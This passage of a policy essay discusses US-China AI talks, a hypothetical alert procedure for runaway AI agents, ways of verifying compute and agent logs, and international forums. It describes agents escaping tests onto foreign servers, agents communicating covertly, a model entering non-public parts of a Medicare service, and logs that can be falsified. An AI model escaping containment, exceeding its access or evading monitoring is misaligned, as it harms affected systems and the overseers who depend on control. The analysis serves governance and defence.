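In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue, as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call to guard against the safety risks of AI but does not mention the incident channel or military AI. Trump gave no details when he spoke of guardrails, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

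The evidence for the military agreement is a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An agent that picked a minor target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers less, but because it is written down, each government can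 quote it to the other.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue, and they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### From the first alert to confirmation

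The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. If C and F had all three, a warning about a runaway agent might go like this:

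1. At 02:10, the developer in C discovers that an agent has left a test and is running on 34 rented servers in F. It calls C's government.
2. C's duty officer assigns the event to an agreed class, "agent out of control, foreign systems affected", for which the first message is due within an hour.
3. The message gives the time of the escape, the servers' addresses and a way to recognise the agent's traffic. It states that nobody in C ordered the intrusion, and leaves out the model's design.
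4. F's duty officer confirms receipt, without accepting C's explanation, and passes the addresses to F's cybersecurity team.
5. C offers something that F can check. It announces that it will cut the agent off from its model at 04:00, and at that moment F's team sees the activity stop on 30 of the servers.
6. F cleans up the other four, where the agent may have switched to another model. C promises to stay out of them.
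7. After a week without activity, both sides send a closing message and agree on a date for a written account.

The fifth step gives F evidence that C can control most of the servers, so F doesn't have to take C's word for that. The promise in the sixth step also matters because an engineer from C who broke into a server in F to delete the agent would look just like an attacker.

This procedure starts only when C notices the escape, which could take days, as it did in the Hugging Face case. A channel used only for admissions would have carried no messages during that attack. F should therefore be able to send C a list of addresses and ask whether the agents came from there. C's government could answer only if its developers had to check their records within hours. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the American proposal.

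### Warnings that nobody believes or wants

F's officials have to consider that the warning may be a cover story for a deliberate attack. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance that an intrusion like this is deliberate. They expect C to send a warning after 80% of accidents, but also after 40% of attacks, to avoid blame. The warning then lowers the chance of an attack only to about 5%. If C also supplies a code that shuts the agent down, which they expect it to do after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the chance falls to about 0.7%. C's warning is therefore more convincing if it includes something that an attacker would not want to give away.

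Recent disputes make American and Chinese warnings harder to believe. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. A Chinese official who reports an escaped model might reasonably worry that the United States will use the report to justify more restrictions.

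A true warning can be unwelcome too. It may reveal that C can see into F's networks, or that C's developer has an unreleased model with abilities F did not know about. F may have to disconnect a hospital system on a rival's advice, and would have to answer to its own public if the alarm proved false. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that one side could misread a technical event as an attack without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

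Warnings also fail when they don't reach the right person. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the military concluded that the rocket was harmless. Regular drills reduce this risk, which is why operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up an AI alert system, but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

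### Checking a rival's promises about AI

If C and F go further and promise to limit the agents they build or use, each will want to check that the other complies. Many technical proposals for checking this begin with chips, because the most capable models need large numbers of them and few companies can make them.

Training a large model is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The chips use over 100 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what such chips were used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors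 would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the run to see whether the snapshots match the record.

An agent at work leaves a much smaller trace. Suppose the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate each wrote 50 tokens a second. If each token took 2 × 10^11 operations and a chip managed 10^14 useful operations a second on this kind of work, the agents would have needed about 120 chips in total. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 2,500 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 120.

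Even then, they might learn only that the chip was running a language model. The same model on the same chip could be renewing prescriptions or searching F's power grid for weaknesses. To tell these apart, inspectors would need the agent's instructions, the tools it could reach and its activity log.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much power it uses | What the chips are computing |
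| Sales records and location checks on chips | Who bought the chips and whether somebody moved them | Secretly made chips, and who is renting the declared ones |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | How much the chips compute, and whether they are probably training a model or running one | The purpose of the work, and agents running elsewhere |
| Inspection of stored records | Which model ran, with what instructions and tools | Anything that somebody deleted, falsified or never recorded |
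| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are too loyal or frightened to talk |

Inspectors could test the records by rerunning a random sample of the logged inputs on the declared model. If the outputs differed by more than small technical variations could explain, somebody had changed the log or used another model. But rerunning inputs wouldn't show what happened on the outside systems that the agent contacted, or reveal a second set of agents that C never logged.

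F would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over suspected back doors in its chips, so they are unlikely to accept a monitor built into a chip by an American company. Both sides could instead design a separate device and take apart random samples of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on staff, such as whistleblower programmes, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. According to the paper, many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

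Arms control offers a precedent for inspections that protect secrets. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and could X-ray containers leaving it to check for banned missiles, without seeing how the factory built the permitted ones. An equivalent for AI might check the size of a training run without copying the model. No similar scan could reveal what an agent is for, so C and F could verify a limit on training much more easily than a promise about how they use their agents.

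### What the UN adds and lacks

A has no part in the channel between C and F, but it is a member of the UN, which established two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss subjects such as transparency and human oversight.

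The panel could tell A's ministry how strong the evidence is that agents behave differently in tests, which two officials could hardly work out alone, but it has no power to test an agent or demand a log. The dialogue lets A meet with C and F, but doesn't make binding rules. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier. Carnegie Endowment's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two obstacles for the UN. The United States and China are rivals, and private companies, which compete fiercely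 with one another, hold most of the capabilities.

Enforcement would be harder still. Just Security points out that international law has no central enforcement mechanism and that political divisions often paralyse the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action against their own developers. It also recalls that over 300 experts and 90 organisations urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not done so.

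The UN's broad membership would be more useful for tests of how agents interact. SIPRI notes that no framework requires or enables companies to test their agents against each other's, and proposes neutral environments for such tests. It suggests that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, could help coordinate them. Unlike the network of institutes, the ITU has both the United States and China as members.

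### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Two weeks before Guterres's appeal, a much smaller group had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. (An older Paris Call, from 2018, contains voluntary norms for cyberspace.)

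The AI firms that signed the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could decide that outside testing is never appropriate, and it could wait six months to send an alert without missing a deadline.

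Although the US government did not make the promise, OpenAI and Anthropic did, so a host government can still ask the two companies directly to keep it.

### Universal forums or small groups

The main argument for universal forums is that an agent can act wherever there is an internet connection. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not help Australia in such a case. A runaway agent can also survive in countries outside the small groups. If six governments remove its copies but a seventh never receives the alert, the agent can spread again from the seventh country.

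Supporters of small groups reply that a text acceptable to every government will contain only weak commitments, and that one reluctant government can delay it for years. A small group can also try out a reporting form or a test and correct it before others join. But a group without the United States and China leaves out the governments with the most power over the leading developers.

Cybercrime treaties give only weak support to the claim that small groups negotiate faster. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, took about four years to negotiate its 2001 convention. Many countries outside Europe have since joined, but Russia and China have not. Both took part in negotiating the UN's own convention, which took five years and was adopted in 2024. Critics fear that governments will use the UN convention to obtain data about dissidents, so wide membership had a drawback besides delay.

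Governments may reach agreement faster by narrowing the subject than by limiting the number of members. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention that requires states to report a nuclear accident to any country it may affect. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. The convention covered little except notification, and the accident had just shown why notification was needed.

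Governments could write an equally short convention for runaway agents, setting out who must warn whom, how quickly and with what information. They could probably agree on that within a year, but not on limits to what C and F may build. Warnings about weapons accidents are voluntary under the nuclear convention, and warnings about military systems would probably have to be voluntary under a convention for agents.
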